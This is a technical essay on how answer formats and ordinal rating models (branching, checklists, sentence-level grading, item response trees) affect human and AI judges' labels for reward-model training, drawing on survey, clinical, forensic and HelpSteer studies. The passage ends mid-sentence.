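*Is it a good idea to optimise question format for mode of data collection?* (Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, 2011) gives the most detailed published figures on extreme answers. It compared asking in steps with showing all the answers at once, in face-to-face, telephone and web interviews in Britain. One question asked whether the standard of living had increased, decreased or stayed the same since the last election, and a follow-up asked whether any change was small, medium or large. On the web, 65.4% of people asked in steps chose one of the two highest or two lowest of the seven answers, compared with 39.2% of those who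 saw all seven at once. The gap was 16 percentage points face to face and 17 by telephone. On a second question, about local shops, the differences were in the same direction but too small to be conclusive.

Two further questions asked for amounts of money, and for these the interviewers did go level by level. They asked whether the household had spent more or less than £300 on groceries in the previous month, then, if less, whether it had spent more or less than £200, and so on until the answer fell into one of six ranges. Each step was a split of the kind used in the rating models, and the steps ran from the middle outward. Where the formats differed significantly, the single question drew more extreme answers than the steps did, though Nicolaas and colleagues advise caution because the pattern was inconsistent. They also had no record of actual spending, so the experiment can't show which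 format was more accurate.

### Why branching might produce stronger answers

A rating model helps narrow down the explanations. Take the earlier example of a response with quality 0.5 and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5. Suppose the rater first answers "at least 2?", then "at least 3?" if yes or "at least 1?" if no. If the rater compares a single impression with each threshold, the cumulative model holds and the order of the questions doesn't matter. The response then gets an extreme grade, 0 or 3, 45% of the time.

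If the rater instead judges the response again at each question, an extreme grade needs two judgements in the same direction. The chance of a 3 is 0.62 × 0.27 = 0.17 and the chance of a 0 is 0.38 × 0.18 = 0.07, which together make only 24%. This account therefore predicts fewer extreme grades with branching, while the other predicts no change. Neither predicts the increase that researchers found for attitudes, so the thresholds must have moved.

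The wording may explain the shift. "A large amount" is one of three options in a follow-up but one of seven on a full list, and people who spread their answers over the options in front of them will choose it more often in the follow-up. Nicolaas and colleagues later interviewed 12 people using both versions. One man had answered "decreased by a large amount" in steps and then picked "medium amount" from a card. When asked why, he replied, "What's a large amount?" He also said that "very good" and "extremely good" meant the same to him. A limit of £300 means the same in either format, which would explain why the money questions showed no such shift.

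More extreme answers could also account for part of the reliability that Krosnick and Berent found. If people chose at random and used all seven points equally, 14% of their answers would match on a second occasion. If 30% of answers fell at each end and the rest were spread evenly, 21% would match, even though the answers were still random. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Columbus gains were largest near the middle, but it is a reason to prefer Sedley's test of whether the answers predict anything.

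Differences in labelling explain only some of the conflict between studies. Nicolaas and colleagues describe a 1984 telephone experiment by Miller in which the branched version had the fuller labels, as in Krosnick and Berent's first three experiments. Miller still preferred the single question, because with branching more people failed to answer and answers to related questions agreed less. Together, the experiments show fairly consistently that branching changes how often people use the strong categories of an attitude scale, but they don't show that it makes the answers more accurate.

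### What carries over to paid raters

The main objection to branching in surveys is that it takes time, but this matters much less when the rater has to read something long. The extra follow-up in the 2006 web survey added about eight seconds over three topics. Physicians in a clinical study described below spent an average of 239 seconds on each answer they graded as a whole.

The possible benefits are smaller too. Telephone respondents have to remember the options, whereas raters see them on a screen. In Krosnick and Berent's national sample, the format made less difference to people with some education beyond high school (8 points) than to those with only a high school diploma (17 points), though that contrast was only marginally significant. Much of the error in grading a long response probably comes from mistakes in reading it, such as missing a false statement in the sixth paragraph,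 which a second question about strength does not correct.

The shift in strong answers matters for reward models because a developer who moves from a single seven-level scale to "which is better?" followed by "by how much?" may get more "much better" labels from the same raters with the same opinions. This would change the training if the loss is weighted by preference strength, as with HelpSteer3. To combine labels from the two interfaces, a developer needs separate thresholds for each and some pairs rated in both.

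The money questions suggest defining each level by something a rater can check. For example, "much better" could mean that the other response contains an error that would mislead the user. The format would then be less likely to change what a level means, whether the rater answers in one step or several.

Going through every level also takes more questions than asking for direction and then strength. With six grades, starting in the middle takes two or three questions per response, while working up from the bottom can take five. A rater who makes a new judgment at each step would give different grades under the two procedures. None of the experiments above involved grading AI responses in steps, so they are indirect evidence on whether doing so would improve reward-model labels.

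### Dividing by level and dividing by criterion

Checklists and rubrics also replace a grade with yes/no questions. A rater might judge whether a response is accurate, complete, clear, and safe. Each of these questions covers a different quality, whereas the splits of an ordinal scale all measure how much of one quality the response has.

Only five of the 16 possible yes/no patterns are consistent for the four splits of a five-grade scale. All 16 are consistent for a checklist of four criteria, because a response can be clear but wrong, or accurate but incomplete. A grade of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 therefore corresponds to one pattern of splits, while a checklist total of 2 can arise in six ways.

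A checklist therefore records more, but someone still has to decide how to combine the answers. If three of the four items concern accuracy, accuracy makes up three quarters of an unweighted total. Splitting one item into two doubles its weight, even if nobody intended it to matter more. With an ordinal scale, the rater weighs the criteria, and the developer can't see how.

Under strong assumptions the two approaches meet. Suppose every criterion reflects the same latent trait θ, each has its own threshold in a logistic yes/no model, and the answers are independent given θ. The number of yeses then has the distribution

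$$P(\text{total} = r) = \frac{\gamma_r\, e^{r\theta}}{\sum_{s=0}^{k} \gamma_s\, e^{s\theta}}$$

where k is the number of criteria and γᵣ depends only on their thresholds. To get γᵣ, take every set of r criteria, multiply together the values of e^(−δ) in each set, and add up the products. For the empty set, γ₀ is 1.

This is exactly the adjacent-categories model in its partial credit form. The threshold between totals of r − 1 and r is log(γᵣ₋₁/γᵣ). Three criteria with thresholds of −1, 0 and 1.5 produce a total that behaves like a single grade with thresholds of −1.37, 0.11 and 1.77. Andrich's thought experiment led to the same model only after discarding contradictory judgements. Here no pattern of answers is contradictory, so none has to be discarded.

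The assumption of a single trait is the weak point here, as it is in the sequential model. It is reasonable for four questions about whether a proof is sound, but much less so for a list that includes accuracy, tone and length. Computing a total for such a list means deciding how much to reward each quality, and the developer has to defend those weights directly.

### How people answer lists of yes/no questions

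The format of a checklist also affects the results. Nicolaas and colleagues gave people a list of eight items and asked some to mark all that applied and others to answer yes or no to each. When asked which measures would reduce poverty, people endorsed an average of 60.9% of the items in the yes/no format and 35.9% in the mark-all format. When asked what they liked about their neighbourhood, they endorsed 72.4% and 49.3% respectively. All 16 items got more support in the yes/no format.

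Skimming does not seem to fully explain why people chose fewer items when marking a list. On the web, marking the poverty list took an average of 19 seconds, while answering item by item took 85. But even people who spent longer than average marking the list chose only 3.1 poverty measures, compared with 4.7 in the yes/no format. Follow-up interviews gave some reason to doubt the extra yes answers. People whose real answer was "it depends" said yes much more often than no, and one woman said that she "erred on the side of 'yes'".

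If raters of AI responses also tend to answer yes, the wording of a checklist will affect its scores. Extra yes answers will raise the score if the question is "Is every claim supported?" and lower it if the question is "Does it contain an unsupported claim?" Mixing the two kinds of question will partly balance the errors in the total score, but not in the scores for individual criteria. Raters will probably report fewer problems if they flag them from a list than if they answer a question about each one.

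### Whole answers and single sentences

A third way to divide the task is by the parts of the text. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CQA-EVAL* by paying six physicians 25 dollars an hour to grade answers to patients' questions. Each of 100 real questions had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three physicians graded each of the 300 answers for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated the risks.

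In what Bologna and colleagues call the coarse format, the physicians graded the whole answer. In the fine-grained format, they graded up to six of its sentences one by one. Both formats used the same three criteria and the same five levels, from "disagree" to "agree". Each physician used both formats at different times.

To compare the formats, the researchers merged the five levels into three. They also combined the sentence grades into yes-or-no grades for the whole answer, which counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect and as relevant if any sentence was relevant. They measured agreement with Randolph's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if raters picked categories at random with equal probability.

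| Criterion | Whole answer | Sentences, three levels | Sentences, combined into yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

Dividing the answer into sentences raised agreement on correctness but lowered it on relevance. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a factual claim in isolation, while relevance depends on how the sentences work together. A background sentence may be irrelevant by itself but still be needed. Their participants gave a similar explanation and found the sentence format harder when context mattered.

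The table's κ of 0.88 for correctness is weaker evidence of careful agreement than it looks. In the sentence format, the average correctness scores were 0.99 for the physicians' answers, 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. If these are the shares of answers judged correct, raters who said "correct" at those rates without reading anything would still agree with each other about 94% of the time, which gives a κ of 0.87. Randolph's κ assumes that chance spreads answers evenly over the categories, so it can be high whether raters judge carefully or just tend to say "correct". Answers with more errors would make a better test.

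The format also changed the ranking. When physicians graded whole answers, those written by other physicians scored 0.78 for correctness, well below the 0.92 and 0.93 of the two AI models. In sentence-by-sentence grading, the physicians' answers ranked first. The AI answers were longer, and Bologna and colleagues think raters may have mistaken length and polish for correctness. If they did, that would be a strong argument for dividing the text, since a reward model can easily learn to reward length. But the experiment doesn't show that they did. Someone who reads the whole answer can also notice a contradiction between two sentences or a missing fact that makes the rest misleading. Someone grading single sentences would miss both.

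Grading six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, nearly twice as long as grading the whole answer. Grading three sentences took about as long as giving a single overall grade, and the results correlated above 0.8 with grades based on six. This may be good enough for ranking systems over many answers, but it is risky for labelling individual answers when one error makes an answer incorrect. If one sentence in six is wrong, a random sample of three misses it half the time. Grading more sentences increases the chance of rejecting a correct answer. A physician who wrongly rejects 2% of correct sentences will reject 11% of flawless six-sentence answers.

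Physicians agreed little in either format on whether an answer communicated the risks. To judge that, a physician has to think of what the answer should have mentioned, and can't point to a sentence when a warning is missing. Bologna and colleagues propose trying a checklist of risks, so that raters would judge each criterion separately and all know what to look for.

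## What models fitted to rating data reveal

Few researchers run experiments on question format, but any developer who collects grades can fit a model to them and check where its predictions are wrong. These errors can reveal a harsh rater, an option that raters rarely use, or a habit that the model leaves out, though they reveal much less about how a rater chooses a grade.

### Different models, nearly the same fit

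In *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable*, Tutz and Berger (2020) fitted cumulative and adjacent-categories models to the same surveys. In one, 2,225 people in the Naples area rated from 1 to 10 how safe they felt in the streets. In another, 2,036 Germans rated their fear of nuclear energy and of climate change from 1 to 7. The table shows each model's deviance, a measure of misfit, so lower is better. The versions "with spread" have an extra term that moves the thresholds together or apart depending on a person's age, sex and other characteristics. With this term, the model can account for a group's tendency to choose the middle or the extremes of the scale, whatever the group's average answer.

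| Question | Cumulative | Adjacent-categories | Cumulative with spread | Adjacent-categories with spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in Naples | 9,949.0 | 9,959.0 | 9,899.7 | 9,902.4 |
| Nuclear energy | 7,544.6 | 7,545.4 | 7,506.4 | 7,508.7 |
| Climate change | 7,178.1 | 7,177.2 | 7,170.6 | 7,171.9 |

For the Naples question, adding the spread term lowered the cumulative model's deviance by 49, far more than nine extra parameters would by chance. With the spread term included, the adjacent-categories model's deviance was only 3 higher than the cumulative model's. The 2,225 answers are therefore about four times as probable under the cumulative model, which is weak evidence in its favor. On climate change, the basic adjacent-categories model fits slightly better.

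Tutz and Berger conclude that the two kinds of model typically fit about equally well, and either would have led them to much the same conclusions about age, sex and place of residence. A good fit from a cumulative model is therefore no evidence that raters compare a single impression with a set of thresholds. The spread term showed that older people and those living outside the city of Naples used the extremes more than their average answers would explain, and that women used them less. A developer with graded labels should probably worry about such habits before the choice between the two models.

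The choice between cumulative and adjacent-categories models can still matter for practical reasons. With data on how often 1,388 older married men visited a doctor, the cumulative model with spread gave unstable estimates, and Tutz and Berger could not fit a more flexible cumulative model. The adjacent-categories versions had neither problem because their thresholds can take any values.

### Separating the rater from the text

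When raters answer several questions about the same text, an analyst needs to separate their severity from the difficulty of each question. The many-facet Rasch model does this within an adjacent-categories model:

$$\log \frac{P(Y = k)}{P(Y = k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here θₙ is the trait of text n, δᵢ is the difficulty of question i, αⱼ is the severity of rater j, and τₖ is the threshold for category k. Suppose θ = 2, δ = 1, and τ = 0. When choosing between the two categories, a rater with a severity of 0.5 picks the higher one 62% of the time, and a rater with a severity of −0.5 picks it 82% of the time.

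In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used this model to compare people with language models. Their data came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 social media comments. People also wrote the comments, so the study concerns ratings of human text, not AI outputs. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment they labelled, ranging from its sentiment to whether it called for genocide. Nine questions had five options, and the tenth asked whether the comment was hate speech, with the options yes, no and unclear.

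Sachdeva and Boudol work in a tradition that keeps the model fixed and treats a poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept. For the human ratings, this approach led to merging many of the answer options. They then had nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate 5,990 of the comments with the original options, and looked at the thresholds for each question.

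| Question | Options kept for human ratings | Language models' thresholds with five options |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5 | In order |
| Respect | 5 | In order |
| Insult | 4 | One step out of order |
| Attack or defend | 4 | In order |
| Humiliate | 3 | In order |
| Status | 2 | One step out of order |
| Dehumanize | 2 | No general order |
| Violence | 2 | No general order |
| Genocide | 2 | No general order |

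The hate speech question also became binary for the human ratings, which reduced the total number of options across the ten questions from 48 to 31. The language models had trouble with the same three severe questions as people, but their thresholds were in order for "humiliate" and "attack or defend", where the human scales needed some options merged.

A developer who checked only agreement would have missed the problem. On a separate set of 70 comments, Sachdeva and Boudol calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On the violence question, alpha was 0.758 for the language models and 0.697 for the humans.

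High agreement and disordered thresholds can occur together. Suppose a five-option question has thresholds of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. At θ = 2, raters choose the top option 97% of the time, and at θ = −2 they choose the bottom one 97% of the time. At θ = 0, the three middle options together get only 23% of the answers. Raters therefore agree about nearly every comment while treating the five-option question as a yes/no question. That may be sensible when the question is whether a comment calls for violence.

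Sachdeva and Boudol compared severity by fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings. All nine language models were less severe than the median person, meaning that they tended to rate the same comments as more hateful. GPT-5.4 had a severity of −0.18 and Llama 3.3 70B had −1.27, so for the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring options were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52).

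However, a single severity figure was too simple to describe each model. All nine models labelled comments as hate speech more readily than their overall severity implied, but they were generally less ready to say that a comment involved dehumanisation, violence or genocide. When a comment told an immigrant to learn the language, 65% of people rated it as dehumanising, but only 22% of the language models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that the models interpret the severe questions more literally. Subtracting one number from each model's ratings would leave errors in opposite directions on different questions.

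The order of the questions also changed some models' severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked about genocide first and sentiment last, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly stricter. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving a higher rating fell by a factor of 1.84. Severity thus depends partly on the questionnaire, and a developer who changes the questionnaire should estimate severity again.

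### What disordered thresholds mean

Andrich takes disordered thresholds as a sign that categories are not working as intended. Adams, Wu and Wilson disagreed in a 2012 paper, and Andrich replied the next year. Tutz, who reviews the exchange, agrees with Adams, Wu and Wilson that the partial credit model does not require ordered thresholds.

Andrich accepts that the model does not force the thresholds into order, and considers this its advantage. A cumulative model always produces ordered thresholds, so it cannot reveal a badly ordered scale. In the thought experiment with independent judges, the judge who decides on distinctions is supposed to apply a higher standard than the judge who decides on passes. If the estimated thresholds are reversed, Andrich concludes that something is wrong with the categories.

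Tutz objects that Andrich assumed ordered thresholds at the start of his thought experiment, so their order can't emerge as a requirement of the model. The partial credit model instead treats the categories as ordered in the sense that, as θ rises, the higher of any two neighbouring categories becomes more likely relative to the lower, whatever the thresholds are. Tutz also denies that threshold order is a property of the data, because thresholds exist only within a model. Disordered thresholds would be an anomaly in a stricter model that required order, but the partial credit model allows them.

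A simple case supports Tutz. Suppose a rater follows a cumulative model with three categories and ordered thresholds of −0.25 and 0.25. At θ = 0, the probabilities of the three categories are 0.44, 0.12 and 0.44. To match them, an adjacent-categories model needs thresholds of 1.26 and −1.26. Because the middle category is narrow, the thresholds are close together in the cumulative model and reversed in the adjacent-categories model, even though the rater is not confused about the order of the categories.

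Andrich still has a point, because a category that is never the most likely answer may not be worth offering. But the category could be narrow because raters can't tell it from its neighbours, because the wording is vague, or because the question really has only two answers. The thresholds don't show which cause applies.

### When to merge levels

Many applied researchers merge categories as soon as they find disorder. *Assessment of Cataract Surgery Outcome Using the Modified Catquest Short-Form Instrument*, for example, recommends collapsing categories until all are in order. This rule often doesn't determine which categories to merge. Take the earlier scale from 0 to 3 with its upper two thresholds swapped (−1, 1.5 and 0), where a 2 is never the most likely grade. Merging 2 with 3 gives three categories whose boundaries, the points where neighbouring categories are equally likely, are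 at −1 and 0.52. Merging 2 with 1 puts them at −1.07 and 0.98. Both merges produce ordered categories, but a 2 counts as a good grade under the first and a mediocre one under the second.

The merged scale also no longer follows a partial credit model exactly. An analyst who merges and refits is therefore testing a new model, and ordered thresholds in the new model don't prove that the merge was right.

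Developers would be safer storing the original grades and merging them only for analysis, if at all. They can check whether a distinction is useful by testing whether it predicts something else. If responses that one rater calls "better" and "slightly better" get the same grades from other raters, merging the two loses little. If the grades differ, the distinction contains information even when its thresholds are disordered. For graded comparisons, a developer who merges two strengths should do so on both sides of the scale, since otherwise swapping the responses would change what the labels mean.

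### Item response trees and response styles

A rating model with one trait has difficulty with a rater who likes extremes. Two people may agree with the same statements, but one writes "strongly agree" where the other writes "agree". An item response tree gives each decision its own trait. Tutz describes a tree by Böckenholt for a six-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with three questions that respondents are assumed to answer in their heads:

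1. Do I agree or disagree?
2. Is my view extreme?
3. If it is not extreme, is it weak?

Each yes-or-no answer follows the usual binary model, with its own trait and threshold, and the probability of a grade is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose two people both have a 70% chance of agreeing with a statement and, if their view isn't extreme, a 40% chance of calling it weak. One gives an extreme answer 20% of the time and the other 60%.

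| Grade | 20% extreme | 60% extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strongly disagree | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 2. Disagree | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 3. Slightly disagree | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4. Slightly agree | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 5. Agree | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 6. Strongly agree | 0.14 | 0.42 |

Their average grades are 4.05 and 4.28, so an analyst comparing averages would think the second person agreed more. The tree attributes the difference to response style, which is possible because each person answers many questions. Someone who gives extreme grades both when agreeing and when disagreeing probably tends to choose extremes, whereas someone who does so only when agreeing may hold strong views on those statements.

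Tutz criticises the basic version for using the order of the categories inefficiently. Once a person has agreed, the tendency to agree has no further effect. Suppose one person has a 95% chance of agreeing and another has 55%. If both agree, the model gives them the same chance of agreeing strongly, as long as they are equally inclined to choose extreme answers. In a graded comparison, the model would treat "much better" purely as a rater's habit, with no information about how far apart the responses are.

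The remedy is to use the first trait again. Tutz describes an approach by Meiser and colleagues (2019) in which the chance of a mild answer from someone who disagrees is

$$P(\text{mild} \mid \text{disagree}) = F\left(\theta^{(2)} + \alpha\theta^{(1)} - \delta^{(2)}\right)$$

Here θ⁽¹⁾ is the tendency to agree, θ⁽²⁾ is the preference for mild answers, δ⁽²⁾ is the threshold for the second question, and α sets how much θ⁽¹⁾ affects the answer to it. With a positive α, a person who nearly agreed is more likely to disagree only mildly.

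Tutz also describes a simpler tree, in which a yes/no question determines the side and a cumulative model then determines the category within that side. Both stages depend on the same trait, rescaled, and a single number γ represents response style. A γ of 1 multiplies the odds of passing each split within the disagreeing side by 2.7 and divides the odds within the agreeing side by 2.7, so responses on both sides shift towards the middle. In the earlier tree for graded comparisons, both direction and strength already depend on the reward gap. Adding one number per rater could similarly account for a tendency to choose "much better".

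Trees are also useful for scales with a neutral option. Tutz cites Kulas and colleagues (2008), who asked whether people choose the middle because they have a moderate view or use it as a "dumping ground" when they are unsure or the question doesn't apply. In the second case, scoring the middle as 3 out of 5 biases the results, because it records a moderate view for people who didn't report one. A tree can first separate neutral answers from the others, then model direction only for the others. Raters who call two AI responses "about the same" may also be unsure.

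### How fingerprint examiners grade their conclusions

Forensic examiners make a graded judgment when they compare a fingerprint from a crime scene with one from a known person. They conclude that the two match, that they don't, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, reanalysed an FBI study in which 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs from a pool of 744.

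The case for a tree is stronger here than for most ratings because the profession prescribes an order for the decisions. As *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* explains, examiners must decide whether the crime-scene print has any value before they compare it with another. Luby and colleagues' tree starts with that decision. The next decisions are whether the pair contains enough information, whether it looks more like a match or a non-match, and whether the examiner is sure enough to reach a firm conclusion.

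Examiners differed most in how readily they dismissed a print as having no value and in how willing they were to commit to a conclusion. These tendencies resemble response styles, but an examiner who rarely commits may let a guilty person go free, and an error rate that leaves out inconclusive answers won't reflect this. The model can also flag individual decisions. For one pair that did not match, it estimated a 78% chance that one examiner would exclude a match, but the examiner called the pair inconclusive and close to a match.

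Luby and colleagues then compared models on a simpler scale of "no value", "inconclusive" and "conclusive". WAIC estimates how well a model would predict new data, and lower values are better.

| Model | WAIC | Prediction error on the fitted data |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, logistic | 13,976 | 0.14 |
| Adjacent-categories, logistic | 14,053 | 0.15 |
| Cumulative, normal, with noise that varies by examiner and item | 40,416 | 0.19 |
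| Tree | 12,484 | 0.12 |

The two logistic models again fitted about equally well, and the expected answers Luby and colleagues calculated from them differed on only 6 of the 744 items. The two cumulative models differed much more in WAIC, so a model's details can matter more than its family.

The tree model fit best, but that alone doesn't show that examiners decide in steps. The tree gives every examiner and item a separate parameter for each decision, while the logistic models place each item at one point on a single scale, so part of the tree's better fit may come from allowing more than one trait.

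Five items show why a single scale can fail. On one of them, 13 examiners said "no value", 3 said "inconclusive" and 13 excluded a match. Across all five, there were 55 answers of "no value", 12 of "inconclusive" and 45 exclusions. Both logistic models gave "inconclusive" as the expected answer because it lies between the two common answers. The tree model gave exclusion. A developer who averages grades makes the same kind of mistake when half the raters call a response excellent and half call it useless.

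Merging categories can also hide disagreement among examiners, as these items show. On its own, the item with 13, 3 and 13 answers would imply adjacent-categories thresholds that are out of order by 2.9. Merging "inconclusive" with either neighbour would remove both the disorder and the evidence that some examiners saw a usable print where others saw none.

*How to make better forensic decisions* models an inconclusive answer without a tree, placing it between two cut-offs on one scale, with exclusion below and identification above. A retest that Luby and colleagues cite is compatible with both the tree and the single scale. Seventy-two examiners judged 25 of their old pairs again, and repeated about 90% of their identifications and exclusions but only 68% of their inconclusive answers. On a single scale, the middle band has an edge on each side, so a small change in impression can more easily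 move an answer out of it. The reasons for being inconclusive were even less stable, with "insufficient information" repeated only 21% of the time, so Luby and colleagues left the reasons out of their expected answers. A tree with a branch for every option on a form may therefore include choices that people don't make consistently.

Researchers can observe thresholds more directly by varying the evidence. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* describes a test in which examiners see a print a little at a time and give a conclusion at each stage. Their answers show how much of the print they need before committing. A similar test for AI responses could add errors one by one and record when a rater's grade drops.

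### Fitting a graded response model to AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to grade responses. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted a cumulative model to seven such judges, released in 2024 and 2025. Each judge graded the same material with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. The model is

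$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

where θⱼ is the quality of response j, and each prompt version p has its own thresholds β and its own α, which sets how sharply the grades respond to quality. If a typo changed nothing, all four versions would have the same thresholds and the same α.

Choi and colleagues chose the cumulative model partly because the partial credit model assumes that ratings are equally sensitive to quality on every prompt. Only the basic version has this limitation, since an adjacent-categories model can also include a slope for each prompt. Their choice is therefore not evidence that the judges compare an impression with thresholds.

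Two main tests measured each judge's consistency. The first measures how much the spread of quality within each grade varies between the prompt versions, and a judge passes if the variation is at most 10%. The second, called marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that doesn't come from uncertainty in the estimates, and a judge passes if it is 0.7 or more.

No judge passed both tests on every criterion. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o passed both on HelpSteer2's helpfulness scale, with reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.84. On coherence, no judge's reliability reached 0.7 and the lowest was 0.40, so a model's reliability as a judge can depend on the criterion it is rating.

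Choi and colleagues also varied the number of grades, using a set of chatbot dialogues. For naturalness, the judges' reliability ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with three grades, from 0.91 to 0.95 with five, and from 0.81 to 0.95 with seven. The results for coherence and engagingness also improved with five grades, but did not consistently improve further with seven. Five grades seem better than three for these judges, but the experiment did not directly test how many grades human raters can use.

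High reliability can also reflect a judge's consistent bias. Choi and colleagues describe θ as genuine quality, but they estimate it separately for each judge, from four ratings that the same language model gives under different prompts. A judge that always prefers longer answers will do so under all four prompts, and θ will include that preference.

On the text tasks, the judges' grades correlated with human grades at about 0.2 to 0.5. On the image tasks, where the judges used 11-point scales, their marginal reliability was the highest in the study, between 0.80 and 0.96, but the correlations with human grades were close to zero.

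## What records of preference labelling show about raters

A model with one latent trait and stable thresholds implies patterns in rater behaviour that can be checked against labelled data. Apart from noise, different raters should rank the same responses in the same order. A rater who sees a pair again should usually give a similar label, and should favour the same response more often if the first preference was strong than if it was weak. Testing these predictions requires individual labels that have not been filtered or averaged.

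### How NVIDIA collected and filtered its comparisons

For HelpSteer2, the vendor Scale AI gave each pair of responses to three to five raters. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then chose one of six preference levels and justified the choice in writing. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that raters would commit to a preference and look harder for small differences. Raters could still answer "neither response is valid" when both were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

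NVIDIA then kept the three labels closest to each other and took their rounded average. If those three spanned more than 2 points, it discarded the pair. For example, a pair labelled −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be discarded, because its closest three labels span 4 points. This rule removed 10% of pairs. A further 22% had a rounded average of 0, and NVIDIA left them out of training. Labels on opposite sides of 0 are within 2 points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, so on each of these pairs two people slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other.

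HelpSteer3 followed nearly the same procedure on a larger scale, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 raters. Wang and colleagues again used Scale AI for general, science and programming tasks, and a second vendor, Translated, for tasks in 13 languages. A single vote of "neither response is valid" now removed the pair. The share of training records with an average of 0 fell to 5.6%, by Khorasani and colleagues' counts.

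NVIDIA measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's κ that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The last column of the table gives the κ that three raters would reach if they picked among the six levels at random and their labels then went through the same filter.

| Stage | HelpSteer2 | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0.489 | 0 |
| Closest three, at most 2 points apart | 0.843 | 0.83 |
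| Without averages of 0 | 0.878 | 0.86 |

The filter can produce high agreement even from labels that contain no information, so only the first figure is good evidence about raters. Wang and colleagues call that level of agreement moderate. HelpSteer3's κ of 0.890 also comes from filtered labels.

In HelpSteer2, 90% of pairs survive the filter, compared with the 28% that would survive with three random labels. Some of that difference comes from having more raters. Among five people, at least three must prefer the same response, and three labels on the same side never span more than 2 points, so the filter can't reject any pair that has five labels. If two people call Response 1 much better and the others give 1, 2 and 3 in favour of Response 2, the dataset records a 2 for Response 2 and leaves out the two strong ratings for Response 1.

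### Evidence that strength carries information

Khorasani and colleagues audited HelpSteer3 by withholding one rater's label at a time. When the remaining raters all favoured the same response, the researchers checked whether the withheld label favoured it too, and whether it did so more often when the others' preferences were strong. The table also shows the result that random labels would give after NVIDIA's filter.

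| Average strength of the other labels | Withheld labels | Same direction | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 90% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 100% |

The difference between the strongest and weakest groups is 3.65 percentage points (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32). Khorasani and colleagues note that this holds only where the remaining raters agree. They add that the difference doesn't show that the levels are evenly spaced, and that it could reflect either a larger gap in quality or a gap that is only larger relative to the noise.

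A more basic problem with the audit is that the filter guarantees the result. If one of the other labels is at least 2, a withheld label within 2 points of it has to be on the same side. Disagreement is possible only when both of the other labels are slight preferences. The published counts match this exactly, since 2,349 unanimous trios and 118 trios with one dissenter would yield the audit's 2,467 records and 7,165 withheld labels. Random labels would show an even larger difference between the groups, so the audit provides no evidence that strength is informative. The same test on unfiltered labels could provide such evidence.

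*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids this problem because it compares people with themselves. Ten participants repeated 75 judgements after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and 73.9% of "much better" labels and 58.6% of "slightly better" ones kept their direction. A threshold model predicts that strong preferences will be more stable, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in six. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 points in favour of the slight preferences to 37 points in favour of the strong ones, and it would be wider if some participants were more consistent than others.

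The retest also counts a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure, which is a strict standard for slight preferences. On a five-point scale, a small shift in impression can cause that one-category change, whereas reversing a "much better" takes a change of at least three categories.

HelpSteer2 allows a different check, because its raters also scored each response individually. The two responses differed by 3 or 4 points in helpfulness for 93.4% of the strongest preferences, and by 1 point for 58.0% of slight preferences. The overall correlation between preference and score difference was 0.90. But the same people gave the scores and the preferences in one sitting, so they may have made the two match. Meta's reward model for Llama 2 provides better evidence, because its accuracy rose steadily with the strength of the label and it had not been trained on the labels it was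 predicting.

The strength of a rater's preference therefore probably carries information about the gap between two responses. Using a single set of thresholds for all raters is harder to defend. Some of the failures can be fixed just by using separate thresholds for each rater or group, some require adding a yes/no decision to the model, and others contradict the assumption of a single trait.

### When separate thresholds are enough

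In HelpSteer3, the general, science and programming labels have two peaks, near −2 and 2, whereas the multilingual labels have one peak near 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements than Translated did, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so produced smaller differences in quality.

Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2, which has one peak. The programming prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones but produced two peaks. A cumulative model could account for vendors' raters using the levels differently by fitting separate thresholds for each vendor, but this would remove a true difference if the responses differed more in quality. As with individual raters, only pairs that both vendors label could show which explanation is right.

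People also differ when they score responses from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on AI conversations. A single reward model supplied a reward r for each response, and each rater j had two numbers that converted it into a score:

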